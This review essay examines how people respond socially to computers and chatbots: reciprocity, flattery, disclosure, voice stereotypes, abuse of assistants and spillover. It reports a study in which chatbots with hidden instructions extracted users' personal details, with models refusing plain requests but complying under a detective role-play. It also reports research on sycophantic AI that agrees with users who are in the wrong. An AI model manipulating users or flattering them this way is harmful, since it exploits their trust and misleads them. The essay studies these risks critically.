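Few studies check properly whether participants believed the cover story, so nobody knows how much of the apparent similarity between responses to humans and responses to agents comes from disbelief. Rubo and Neumann recommend telling participants the truth where possible and using more anonymous records of how people treat service robots and other agents outside the laboratory. Anonymous records would also reduce the researchers' influence. People behave differently when they merely know that somebody may watch a recording later, so a participant who is kind to a robot may be thinking of the human audience.

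### Habit and experience

The mindlessness account predicts that experienced computer users will respond more socially than beginners, because people pay less attention to tasks they have practised. Testing this prediction doesn't depend on what participants say about themselves. In an informal survey by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, most computer users expected the opposite, because experts know best that a computer is only a tool.

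In the 2004 experiment on flattery, experienced users tended to believe a computer that flattered them, felt better for it and judged its performance more favourably, while less experienced users did not. This result conflicts with the novelty explanation of the failed politeness replication, under which social responses should fade with practice.

Johnson and Gardner tried to extend the finding with 60 students, who worked alone, in a team of people or in a team that included a computer. Among experienced students, those with a computer teammate rated the computer's information lower than the others did, said the computer had influenced them less and moved their own answers away from its answers. Johnson and Gardner interpret this as a "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider.

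This interpretation is possible, but it counts hostility to a computer teammate as a social response, and warmth would have counted as one too. Experienced users may also have rejected the computer's advice because they knew some of the limits of computers. Neither experiment manipulated participants' experience with computers, and heavy computer users in the early 2000s probably differed from other students in many ways, including how much they liked computers. Johnson and Gardner acknowledge that there was very little evidence of a link with experience.

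### Direct and indirect measures

Researchers can also measure a response indirectly. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used both direct and indirect measures with people who had just talked to a chatbot. For the indirect measure, participants described their impression of the chatbot in at least three sentences. Someone who would deny that a chatbot is humanlike may still write that it was patient and seemed interested.

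*(Hu)man-Like Robots*, a study of how people perceive robots' gender, asked participants to name robots introduced with masculine, feminine or neuter wording. The wording did not significantly affect participants' direct ratings of the robots' gender. But participants gave robots introduced in the masculine more nicknames and fewer functional names than those introduced in the neuter, and tended to give them more male names. Feminine wording did not produce more female names. The naming task therefore revealed an effect that the ratings missed, but the effect was inconsistent, and giving a robot a nickname is not clearly unconscious.

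Explicit and implicit measures can also agree. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *He or she?*, found with both that people tend to assume a chatbot is male. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, report that the default in Han, Lee and colleagues' study weakened to roughly neutral for a nursing chatbot. Since the bias appears even when researchers ask about gender openly, people are evidently neither hiding it nor wholly unaware of it, though they may not know where it comes from.

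Guilbeault and Desikan's own research suggests one possible source. For about 100,000 English words and phrases, they compared concreteness ratings, from one (abstract) to five (concrete), with how strongly language models associate each word or phrase with men or women. The most feminine tenth had an average concreteness rating of 3.42, and the most masculine tenth 2.83. The first words people said in response to an abstract word also tended to be more masculine, although nobody had mentioned gender. A chatbot with no body is fairly abstract, so the same association might make "he" come to mind more easily. This is speculative, and the association is weak (the average correlation was 0.17).

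People may be fully aware of a response that researchers measure indirectly. A low correlation between indirect measures and direct answers doesn't prove a lack of awareness either. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, implicit and explicit bias scores were unrelated among both men (r = -0.001) and women (r = 0.02), and women scored higher than men on the implicit measure and lower on the explicit one. People may have been unaware of their implicit bias, but the two tests may also have measured different things, or one of them may have been too unreliable to correlate with anything.

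Behaviour that people don't deliberately control is more promising evidence. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) recorded 40 students with a hidden camera. The students smiled in response to about 13 per cent of a supposedly human interviewer's questions, compared with 8 per cent of a supposed program's. Their ratings did not reliably differ, as one would expect if they hadn't noticed how differently they were behaving. But Aharoni and Fridlund calculated that they had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real difference in the ratings, so the contrast between the smiles and the ratings may be an accident of the small sample.

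The smiles also show that a response can go unnoticed without being mindless in Nass and Moon's sense. Even if the students didn't know how much they were smiling, they smiled less when they believed they were dealing with a program, so that belief affected how much they smiled.

Bodily reactions such as heart rate are harder for participants to fake, but they are not specifically social. Rubo and Neumann point out that heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol also rise during difficult tasks that involve no other person. People also get upset when programs exclude them from the ball-tossing game Cyberball, and knowing that the other players are programs does not seem to prevent this. But part of the upset may just be frustration at having nothing to do. A 2023 analysis by Rubo and Munsch found that the estimated effect of exclusion halved when they left out a questionnaire that may measure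 this frustration.

Another test is to distract participants, perhaps by having them remember an eight-digit number while they rate a tutor. Pretending and working out what an experimenter wants both take attention, so a response that depends on either should weaken. An automatic response should persist, or even grow if people normally restrain it. The result would be weaker evidence about mindlessness in Langer's sense, which is compatible with careful thought. For example, a listener who takes it for granted that the tutor is a woman but deliberates over the tutor's mark might mark her down less when distracted.

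### What people know about their own responses

Users know about some of their social behaviour. In *Gender similarity effects in human-AI interaction*, Ibrahim, Telle and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire on how people behave towards chatbots, covering reciprocity and emotional rapport, and tested it with 933 people. The answers formed a reliable scale and helped to predict how much people trusted AI, even after allowing for how humanlike they said it was. A questionnaire can record only behaviour that people have noticed, so it can't show how much they miss. But the results contradict the idea that users generally deny treating machines socially, as participants did in the 1990s. Chatting to a computer may have become so ordinary that people are no longer embarrassed to admit it.

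The same study shows how people can know what they do without knowing why. Both men and women anthropomorphised AI more when they perceived it as their own gender. Each person could report their own behaviour, but the link with gender appeared only in comparisons between people.

To show that a response is unconscious, researchers would need an effect that replicates, evidence that participants did not notice it, and reason to think they were not concealing it. Stereotyping by voice is the most plausible candidate, because the listener has nothing to compare the voice with. But the evidence that participants did not notice it is mainly their own denials, and the effect was uncertain when Jones and Zellou tested for it with modern voices. Researchers have mostly assumed that ethnic favouritism is unconscious. Mahmood and Huang's participants followed the dark-skinned agent more without rating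 it higher, but they could have been overcompensating deliberately.

### Would users endorse the response?

Awareness matters here partly because of what users would think of their responses if they found out about them. Psychologists routinely explain an experiment to participants once it is over and could easily ask them then, but they seem to use the opportunity mostly for other purposes. Aharoni and Fridlund explained the study to their students and then asked for permission to keep the video. Han and colleagues told participants that the AI manager had awarded the bonus at random, but their published surveys contain no question about whether people minded having judged the manager by its face.

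Han and colleagues mention one relevant finding, from a 2025 study by Claudy and colleagues. When users could choose an AI's gender, some corrected for the stereotype, especially women choosing an agent for a male-dominated field. This suggests that some people reject the stereotype when they have to think about it, but choosing an agent is different from learning that one has already treated an agent unfairly.

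A study of endorsement should first establish how each person responds to male and female voices. Researchers could play every participant 40 short answers to technical questions, half in male voices and half in female ones, and ask them to mark each answer out of ten. They would also vary the accent, speed and length of the answers so that gender did not stand out. If a participant's marks vary by about 1.5 points, the gap between their averages for male and female voices will have a margin of error of about 0.9. That is precise enough to tell the laptop user about a two-point penalty, but not to tell someone else about a half-point gap. For that second person, the researchers could honestly report only the group average.

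Before seeing the result, participants would guess whether the voice had affected their marks and by how much, which would measure their awareness directly. After seeing it, they would say whether they believed it and, separately, whether they minded it. They could then revise their marks and choose a voice for later sessions. People may change their marks simply because they are invited to, so a comparison group would get the same chance to revise after learning about something unrelated to gender, such as the effect of an answer's length.

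Few people would openly approve of rating women lower, so some participants should answer indirectly, by counting how many statements in a list they agree with. The study should also include a response that people may well be happy with, such as thanking the agent, to check that the questions don't lead participants to disown whatever they did.

Finally, participants would come back a month later and mark a new set of answers. Some of those who disowned the penalty might have stopped applying it, while others might still mark the female voices down without wanting to.

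## How can these responses be used against the user?

A company can profit from a social response whether or not the user notices it. The subscriber who kept paying out of guilt knew where the guilt came from. The chatbot's sad message was a cue that triggered the rule against hurting somebody who has done no wrong, and the subscriber followed that rule by continuing to pay the company.

Other social cues and rules can lead users to trust an agent more or tell it more. Between people, these rules tend to benefit both sides over time, since someone who returns a neighbour's favour can expect help again. An agent doesn't benefit from a favour or a secret, so whatever the user gives it goes to whoever runs it. Showing that a social response harms users requires evidence at each step, because a user may like an agent without obeying it, or obey it without being harmed.

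### Favours, secrets and flattery

In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether people return favours to a computer. A computer appeared to search the web for information that each of 76 participants needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In a seemingly unrelated task, participants then compared colours, supposedly to help the computer build a palette that matched human vision, and could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half did this on the same computer and half on another, identical one.

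Participants who had received useful results completed an average of 11.0 comparisons if they stayed with the computer that had helped them, and 5.9 if they moved to another one. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds compared with 60). Fogg and Nass report that their work was better too, but they measured quality by the number of correct answers, and people who do nearly twice as many comparisons will usually get more right. Participants who had received mediocre results made more mistakes for the same computer than for a different one, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation.

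The experiment had 19 people in each group, nearly as few as the original politeness study, and its printed test statistics do not match the significance levels beside them, so the doubling may be a considerable overestimate. But the experiment measured how much work people did, which is harder to dismiss as courtesy than answers on a questionnaire. The favour was also a kind of data labelling that AI companies normally pay for.

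Fogg and Nass suggested that an agent might earn a favour from the user without doing anything extra, if its designer presented its existing work as help. They also suggested replacing an agent that has performed badly with a different one, so that the user doesn't retaliate. A company that did both would keep the goodwill its agents had earned while avoiding much of the resentment when one failed.

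People also tend to confide in those who confide in them. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that consumers' willingness to reveal intimate information through a computer depended on reciprocity and on the sequence of the exchange. A second experiment gave evidence that such exchanges affect how consumers behave afterwards. *Brains or Beauty* (Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski, 2017) describes a related 1998 paper by Moon, in which computers that gradually disclosed more about themselves obtained more personal information and were more likely to sell a product. The seller gives up nothing in return, because no one could use a computer's "disclosures" against it.

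The best-known experiment on flattery by computers is Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), in which 41 people received sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback from a computer while working on a task. According to Yuksel and colleagues, flattered participants thought they had performed better and rated the interaction more highly. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, people who knew the praise was random liked the program as much as those who thought it was accurate, then angrily denied that the praise had affected them. Groups of about 14 people are too small to establish that flattery works as well as sincere praise, but people evidently responded to praise even when they knew it was empty.

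Liking the computer did not always lead people to do what it suggested. In a 2008 experiment by Lee, which Yuksel and colleagues also describe, flattery improved people's impression of a computer but made them suspicious of its feedback and less willing to accept its suggestions. Lee argues that flattery briefly makes people mindful, so they examine what the computer tells them.

### The same rules in newer chatbots

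Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, 2025) tried to get people to reveal personal details to chatbots. They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available language models with four sets of hidden instructions. One set of instructions was only to chat, and the other three were to collect personal information. The chatbot either asked outright, answered the user's question before asking, or did the latter while also offering sympathy. The sympathetic version, which they call reciprocal, validated the user's feelings, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

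The ordinary chatbot collected almost no information from users. The sympathetic one collected significantly more, but significantly less than the two blunter ones, although all three asked about equally often. Zhan and colleagues still call the sympathetic chatbot's social strategy the most effective, because it aroused so little suspicion. Users trusted this chatbot as much as the ordinary one, and one user said its manner "made me feel comfortable enough to share more information about my concerns".

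Users of the blunter chatbots were also more likely to lie. Zhan and colleagues confirmed false answers from 40 people, mostly by checking them against the recruitment website's records. Of these, 33 had used a blunter chatbot, four the sympathetic one and three the ordinary one. The count of details disclosed included false ones, so it overstates how much accurate information the blunter chatbots collected.

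This experiment cannot show that reciprocity caused the effect, because the sympathetic chatbot did several things at once. For example, it promised confidentiality, which would reassure people on a printed form too. But the experiment does show that such an agent takes little effort to build. The models refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal information, but complied when told to play a role such as a detective.

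Tests that isolate self-disclosure have had mixed results. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that an agent's disclosures help only if they seem relevant and appropriate. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot that disclosed a lot about its supposed past conversations had the opposite effect from what the researchers expected. Participants doubted that it was really sharing anything, and one said it was "just like trying to trick me into talking".

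Users may confide more in an agent that claims no relationship with them. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as a companion that remembered past chats with one that presented itself as a stranger each time. When the first conversation was about emotions, people were more comfortable confiding in the stranger. When it was about facts, they were equally comfortable with both but enjoyed the companion more. This fits Moon's finding about sequence, but it also means that a company seeking private information will not always get more of it by making its agent friendlier.

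Current chatbots flatter people mainly by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on nearly 12,000 prompts, including posts from a web forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time when the forum's users had judged the poster to be wrong (Fortune, 2026).

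Cheng and colleagues then gave more than 2,400 people flattering or less flattering responses to such conflicts. Some of the conflicts were invented and others came from the participants' own lives. Those who received flattery were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

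Part of this difference may be due to criticism rather than flattery. In the experiment with invented conflicts, the other model was instructed to criticise the user politely, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. It is also unclear whether this is a social response, since somebody who reads that they were right has been given a reason to think so, even if it is a bad one. The company clearly benefits, however, and if it trains a model on users' ratings, the model will tend to become more flattering even if nobody asks for flattery.

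The clearest evidence from ordinary business is *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, in which a truck-sharing platform's chatbot telephoned 11,000 truck drivers, randomly assigned to hear different versions of it. Adding interjections and filler words increased the chance that a driver responded by at least 5.6 per cent, the length of the call by 24.9 per cent and the chance that the driver intended to accept an order by 10.1 per cent, and drivers also disclosed more information. The additions still helped when the chatbot said at the start that it was a chatbot, so the drivers were not simply mistaking it for a person.

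The platform has since been adopting the changes. A cue unrelated to the quality of the job affected drivers' real decisions in a way that benefited the company running the agent. But the experiment measured the platform's results, not the drivers' earnings, and drivers who accepted more orders may have been glad of the work.

### Voices that seem safe

Enjoying a humanlike voice assistant may also make people worry less about security. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, published in October 2026, describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen, a business professor, and colleagues. They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly attitudes are related along paths the researchers propose. Users who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who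 enjoyed it more perceived less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it.

Human likeness was linked to lower perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, and did not reduce it directly. Chen says the relationship was curved, with perceived risk falling faster as people became more comfortable. He thinks users cannot easily judge the technology behind the voice, so they judge it by how it makes them feel.

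A survey like this cannot establish that the voice makes people feel safe, because people who already feel safe with an assistant may enjoy it more and describe it more warmly. AIhub (2024) reports a similar pattern among people who listened to clips of Alexa, Google Home and Siri. A humanlike voice was associated with friendliness, and friendliness with feeling safe, but that study relied on the same kind of modelling.

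Experimental evidence is patchier. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that either wrote its answers or also spoke them, and that called itself either "I" or "the system". People thought the information was more accurate when they heard it as well as read it. Using "I" also raised perceived accuracy and lowered perceived risk, but in only one of the contexts tested.

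Enjoyment may make people less careful even without social cues. Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns* describes research in which more interactive mobile apps seemed more playful and made users less vigilant about privacy when they signed up. An app can be playful without a voice or a face, so Chen's result may be due more to enjoyment than to treating the assistant as a person.

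Users may rely less on warmth when they think more is at stake. Su's (2026) student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, compared supportive and precise advice on cybersecurity and public health. Trust based on feelings predicted whether people followed the advice only when the risk was low, while trust based on competence predicted it whatever the risk. This gives users some protection, but only if they recognise that a risk is serious. If a friendly voice makes a risk seem smaller, it may also make people more likely to rely on its friendliness.

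### How software could learn to match customers

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses sales agents with computer-generated faces and voices. Its software tries different combinations on different customers and keeps those that sell most. Of every 1,000 customers, 23 buy something when the agent seems to belong to their own ethnic group, compared with 20 when it seems to belong to a different one, so the software keeps the agents that match.

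That difference is small, but the software can detect it. A test with about 37,000 customers in each condition has an 80 per cent chance of giving a statistically significant result, and a large shop might have that many customers in a few days. The software does not need data on anyone's ethnicity. It uses names, postcodes, languages and past purchases to work out which face sells best to which customers, and then shows each customer the face that sells best to people like them. Nobody at the shop chose to match faces to customers by ethnicity, and the weekly report shows only that personalised agents have raised sales by 15 per cent.

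The customers are unlikely to notice either, since each sees only one agent. If matching never puts anybody off, 977 of the 1,000 would buy nothing from either agent, and 20 would buy from both. Only three buy because of the match, and they can explain the purchase by saying they liked the coat.

To discover the matching, the shop would have to record customers' ethnicity and compare it with the faces they saw. Many companies avoid collecting such data, often for good reasons. With a million customers a month and a profit of £10 per sale, the shop earns an extra £30,000 a month.

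The three extra customers may be perfectly happy with their coats. But the software measures sales, not regret, so it would use matching just as readily to sell expensive loans or useless warranties. Experiments on ethnic matching have had conflicting results, and in some, people responded better to Black agents whatever their own ethnicity. Software that learns from sales would use whatever increased them, even if researchers never resolved the conflict. If it compares enough faces across enough groups of customers, it may also adopt some pairings because of chance differences in sales, and then treat people differently by ethnicity without even making money from it.

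Companies already run tests of this kind, though people design them. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments with 123,946 calls from a sales chatbot. The voice's apparent age had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. No voice was best for everyone, and the effects of voice features varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call was on a weekday. Jia and colleagues conclude that companies should fit the voice to the situation.

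Some of these differences between groups may be due to chance. But if even a few are real, a study that finds no average effect of an agent's gender is little reassurance, because software can search for the customers whom the agent's gender does affect.

### What researchers foresaw and what has happened

Laura Weidinger and colleagues published an influential list of risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). The risks they listed for conversation included relying too much on an agent that seems human, exploiting users' trust, and promoting stereotypes through an agent's apparent gender or ethnicity. They classed the exploitation of trust as "anticipated", meaning it needed further study, and the stereotypes as "observed", because commercial assistants were already presented as submissive women.

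Weidinger and colleagues recognised that people may disclose private matters to an agent because it seems human, or because it isn't human and they need not fear its judgement. The results with the stranger chatbot support this. But their concern about stereotypes was mainly that a female secretary program reinforces a view of women. The invented shop uses an agent's apparent identity to sell things to the person looking at it. This combines two of their risks, and someone checking for each separately could easily miss it.

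*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, lists features that make an assistant seem human, including claims to be like the user ("We're both extroverts") and to belong to a group ("As a Black woman, I disagree"). The report argues that these features are unlikely to do harm by themselves, but that they encourage trust and emotional attachment. Users may then give away private data, let the assistant make decisions for them or turn to it in a crisis it cannot handle.

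Gabriel and colleagues add that an assistant can undermine a user's autonomy even if neither it nor its developers meant to, and the shop fits this description. They also discuss a more deliberate case, an imagined online casino that offers gambling addicts free bets whenever their cursor movements suggest they are about to leave. Whether either case counts as manipulation is a separate question.

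The exploitation of trust was still a forecast in 2021, but there is now evidence of it. Zhan and colleagues have shown that a chatbot can extract personal details while seeming trustworthy, and the truck platform has used humanlike speech to get more orders accepted. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) cites more serious cases, including litigation after the death of a young user who was intensely attached to a companion chatbot. It argues that in the reported cases each message was warm and appropriate, and that the harm came from the pattern of messages over time.

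A lawsuit cannot show how often such harm occurs, or what would have happened without the chatbot. Deep attachment may also involve a sincere belief that the chatbot cares, which is anthropomorphism rather than a mindless response. But most of the experiments described here were too short to detect any harm that builds up over many exchanges.

### When is trust misplaced?

Social ease also helps users, so removing it would have drawbacks. The woman in Pakistan asked about her health only after a feminine verb made her comfortable. Gabriel and colleagues warn that people who trust a capable assistant too little miss out on its help. But some benefits of this kind do not come from human likeness. In the University of Kansas' *Study finds people prefer AI chatbots when discussing embarrassing health info*, people preferred chatbots for embarrassing subjects because they were anonymous and did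 not judge, but preferred a human when they were angry.

Gabriel and colleagues point out that trust always means trusting somebody to do something. Users can trust an assistant, or the company behind it, to be competent or to act in their interests. Enjoying an agent's company is not in itself a mistake about any of these, but trust is misplaced when the agent's pleasantness makes users more confident about things it gives no evidence for, such as whether an answer is correct or who will read the conversation.

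One way to check a cue is to ask whether it would change if the agent became less trustworthy in that respect. An assistant that began giving wrong answers about wireless connections would keep the same voice, and a health chatbot would sound just as kind after its owner began selling transcripts. The feminine verb could reasonably make the woman in Pakistan feel less embarrassed, but she would have been wrong to infer from it that no man could read her messages. The same check applies to distrust, since a female voice did not make the laptop user's assistant any less accurate.

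Warmth from a person is better evidence of good intentions than warmth from an agent, because it takes time and attention, and people who fake it risk being found out by someone who knows them. A company can give an agent a warm manner with a line of instructions, whatever its intentions towards the user.

Users do not seem to make much allowance for this. Yuksel and colleagues had people answer four sets of 15 questions with suggestions from on-screen agents that varied in reliability and attractiveness. Attractiveness affected how far people trusted the agents at least as much as reliability did, and perhaps had more effect on how accurate they thought the suggestions were, although the researchers had expected reliability to matter more. The attractive agents also had more humanlike voices, which may explain part of the effect, but neither looks nor voice made the suggestions more accurate.

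## Do habits formed with agents carry over to other people?

Researchers call it spillover when someone carries habits or attitudes from dealing with agents into dealing with people. Someone who trusts an agent too much mostly harms themselves, but a habit of ordering a female-voiced assistant about could also harm women, who had no say in it.

The worry is that agents invite stereotyped or abusive treatment, and that people who treat agents this way then behave worse towards other people. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim and very little for the second, but writers often treat the abuse of chatbots as if it established both. For example, *Voices that Care Differently* (Chin and Yi, 2022) states that abusers' actions can be "reinforced and transferred to real life" when introducing a study of how agents might discourage abuse.

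### How often people abuse agents

De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, analysed the words in spontaneous conversations with Jabberwacky, an entertainment chatbot that had won the 2005 Loebner Prize for humanlike conversation. Ten per cent of the word stems were abusive, and about 11 per cent of the sample concerned hard-core sex. De Angeli told Tysome of Times Higher Education that fun could not entirely explain this, because some users seemed to want to put the machine in its place. Others treated it with respect, like a new friend.

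In *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, De Angeli (2009) reviews this and similar research and reports that explicit abuse was common regardless of the conversation's intended topic or the agent's appearance. One of the studies looked at adolescents talking to a female on-screen tutor. De Angeli also reproduces a conversation in which the chatbot Jabberwacky answered an obscenity by asking whether the user liked cake, and the user still went on to a long pornographic exchange.

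These results fit CASA poorly, since few people would talk to a stranger like this. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that users treat a talking computer as something "not quite an object yet not quite human". *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) reports that De Angeli and Brahnam also thought users knew their words were harmless. If so, these users were following a rule for machines rather than one for people, so the habit is less likely to carry over.

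It is harder to say how often people abuse the assistants they use every day. Lima and Morisseau point out that Apple, Amazon and Google do not release customers' conversations, so researchers often write the insults themselves and study the assistants' replies. Even a full record would not show why people insult assistants, because some insults are jokes and some only vent frustration, as people do at objects that don't work.

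Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, obtained real messages that people had sent to three systems. Alana was a chatbot with a female name and voice that competed in Amazon's 2018 Alexa challenge. CarbonBot tried to sell carbon offsets on Facebook Messenger, and the third system was a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. At least three gender studies students rated each of 6,837 messages. They marked the message as abusive in 27.2 per cent of ratings for Alana, 21.2 per cent for ELIZA and 6.7 per cent for CarbonBot.

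Only the CarbonBot figure is an estimate of how common abuse was, because the students rated all of its messages. For the other two, the researchers picked many conversations because they contained words from lists of profanities and slurs. CarbonBot also told users that it was recording them for research, which may have restrained some of them. The study is better evidence of what kind of abuse people send than of how common it is. Users aimed 92 per cent of the abuse at the system itself, whereas people on Twitter mostly abuse third parties. About 40 per cent was sexual harassment, 19 per cent sexism and 12 per cent attacks on the system's intelligence.

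### Where "up to 50 per cent" comes from

Some recent commentary gives a much higher figure. *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), an essay by the law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa, cites a 2025 study as finding that up to 50 per cent of human-machine exchanges were verbally abusive. Carroll, in *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?*, repeats the figure and traces it to an article in the Journal of Development Policy and Practice.

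That article is Gupta and Chhabria (2026), in *Allusions of Dystopian Technocultures*, first published online in August 2025. Its abstract describes an analysis of how AI affects women through sex work and care work, and mentions no count of conversations. The 50 per cent figure therefore probably comes from an earlier source, which neither Vijeyarasa nor Carroll identifies. They also do not say which agents people were talking to, or whether an "exchange" was a single message or a whole conversation.

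The figure depends heavily on whether it counts messages, conversations or users. If one message in 20 is abusive and the abuse falls at random, about 40 per cent of ten-message conversations will contain some. A survey that asks people whether they have ever sworn at a chatbot will give a higher figure still. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey in which nearly 70 per cent of users admitted doing so. "Up to" also means that 50 per cent is the top of a range. Without the original count, the figure can't show how often people abuse assistants.

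techUK's *Inclusive Conversational AI* gives a more modest estimate, with about 5 per cent of conversations being sexualised in its writers' own research, although the developer of the chatbot Mitsuku reported up to 30 per cent. These rates probably differ because the chatbots and their users do. People who visit an entertainment chatbot to see what it will say have more reason to provoke it than people who want to offset a flight.

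### Female bodies and voices

Agents that seem female attract more sexual abuse. De Angeli's review describes harassment as frequent whenever an agent has a humanlike female body. In *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) used their own dictionary of sexual slang and insults to compare the logs of nine chatbots. Three had male bodies, three had female bodies, one had a robot body, and two, one male and one female, had no body. Users directed more swearing and sexual attention at the female chatbots. A chatbot's gender affected how users spoke to it more than which subjects they raised.

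Vijeyarasa cites a 2023 experiment with a similar result, in which sex was the focus of 18 per cent of interactions with a female-bodied agent, 10 per cent with a male-bodied one and 2 per cent with a robot of no gender. She also mentions that the Brazilian bank Bradesco's chatbot received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in a year, but the rate of harassment can't be calculated without the total number of messages.

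In *ConvAbuse*, too, Alana received more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than CarbonBot, which had no gender, or ELIZA, which had only a female-sounding name. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a name alone may not be enough to prompt strong stereotypes. But Alana was the only one of the three that people spoke to aloud, and the ELIZA conversations were more than ten years older, so Alana's voice may not explain the difference. In the comparison of nine chatbots, users looking for a sexual conversation may have picked the female ones, if they could choose.

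The pattern is still consistent enough to be fairly persuasive, and it fits the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, in which people exploited female-labelled partners more often than male-labelled ones. It also weakens the idea that abusive users are simply following a rule they apply only to machines. They may know that nobody is there to be hurt, but they choose their insults according to the machine's apparent sex, and they learned at least that part of the behaviour from dealing with people. Spillover would mean carrying habits from agents to other people, which abuse logs cannot show because they record only conversations with the agent.

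### UNESCO's argument about obedient assistants

The best-known argument that female assistants harm women appears in a 2019 UNESCO report by West and colleagues. Its title, "I'd blush if I could", was Siri's reply to a user who called it a bitch. Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that" by the time the report was published, but West and colleagues argued that the assistant was as submissive as before.

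Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, summarise the concern that when female-gendered systems give submissive or flirtatious answers to abuse, they reinforce the idea that women are subservient. The number of people who use such systems adds to this concern. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* estimates that Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant, all traditionally female-sounding, together had 92.4 per cent of the American market for smartphone assistants.

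An article on the UNESCO report that The Hustle linked to explains how the harm might arise. It cites psychologist Calvin Lai, whose research on unconscious bias indicates that the more people encounter an association between gender and a role, the more likely they are to adopt it. Someone who hears a woman's voice obey every command may come to expect women to obey, and perhaps punish those who don't.

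This mechanism does not depend on abuse, since even a polite user would hear a female voice in the role of assistant many times a day. Changing the voice would therefore address the problem even if users stayed just as rude, while making assistants firmer with abusive users would leave much of it unsolved.

The argument depends on people hearing the assistant as a woman, which some apparently do not, and on the assistant having some effect beyond that of a lifetime of exposure to the same stereotype in offices, films and families. Lai's research is about associations in general, so it makes the effect plausible but does not show how large it would be. Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, asks whether assistants promote gender bias or only reflect it, and a one-time survey of users could not show which.

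UNESCO's description of how assistants behave is also less accurate than it was. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subjected current assistants to repeated scripted abuse while asking for help with a harmless task. Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually refused outright to continue in 24 of 48 conversations. Claude Fable 5 never did, but it usually withdrew in a milder way.

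Researchers could test UNESCO's claim by giving households an assistant with a male or female voice, chosen at random, and measuring attitudes to women before and several months after. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. The nearest result comes from a 2021 study by Winkle and colleagues, in which a robot expressed feminist views to schoolchildren. Lima and Morisseau report that this reduced gender bias among boys and made the robot more credible to girls. The result is evidence that an agent can influence attitudes to gender, but children who hear an argument learn in a different way from users who absorb a stereotype from a voice.

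### What people do afterwards

The most direct test of spillover is in *How Human is AI?* (2026). About 150 people worked with ChatGPT in one of four conditions. One group blamed it for performing badly, and another encouraged it to feel proud. All the participants then wrote an email without AI help to an imaginary subordinate who had admitted skipping a required test before a product launch. They were asked to write the reply they would really send.

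Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion in the email than those who had praised it, with average scores of 2.21 and 1.38. The gap was about 0.7 standard deviations and statistically significant (p = 0.032). It remained when the researchers controlled for email length.

This is evidence of spillover, but it is limited. The difference between these two groups does not show whether blame made people harsher or praise made them gentler. The email came soon after the conversation, so a passing bad mood could explain the difference, and blaming a printer might have had the same effect. A habit would have to last at least until the next day. The subordinate was also imaginary, and people may be more careful with a colleague they will see again.

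Research on companion chatbots covers longer periods but relies more on self-reports. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found that people who anthropomorphised the chatbot more reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. People with a stronger desire for social connection tended to anthropomorphise it more. Guingrich and Graziano interpret these results to mean that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which in turn lets it affect their other relationships.

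The study assigned people to conditions at random, but it could not randomly assign how humanlike they found the chatbot. Someone who takes the conversations seriously may both describe the chatbot in human terms and credit it with changing their life. If the chain is real, though, spillover would be strongest among people who think of the agent as something like a person, and weaker among those who respond mindlessly while knowing it is software.

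Some effects on other relationships appear to be good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which people who used a companion became less lonely than a comparison group and felt more connected to their university. It also cites a survey in which 18 per cent of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions, presumably hoping that the practice would help them with other people.

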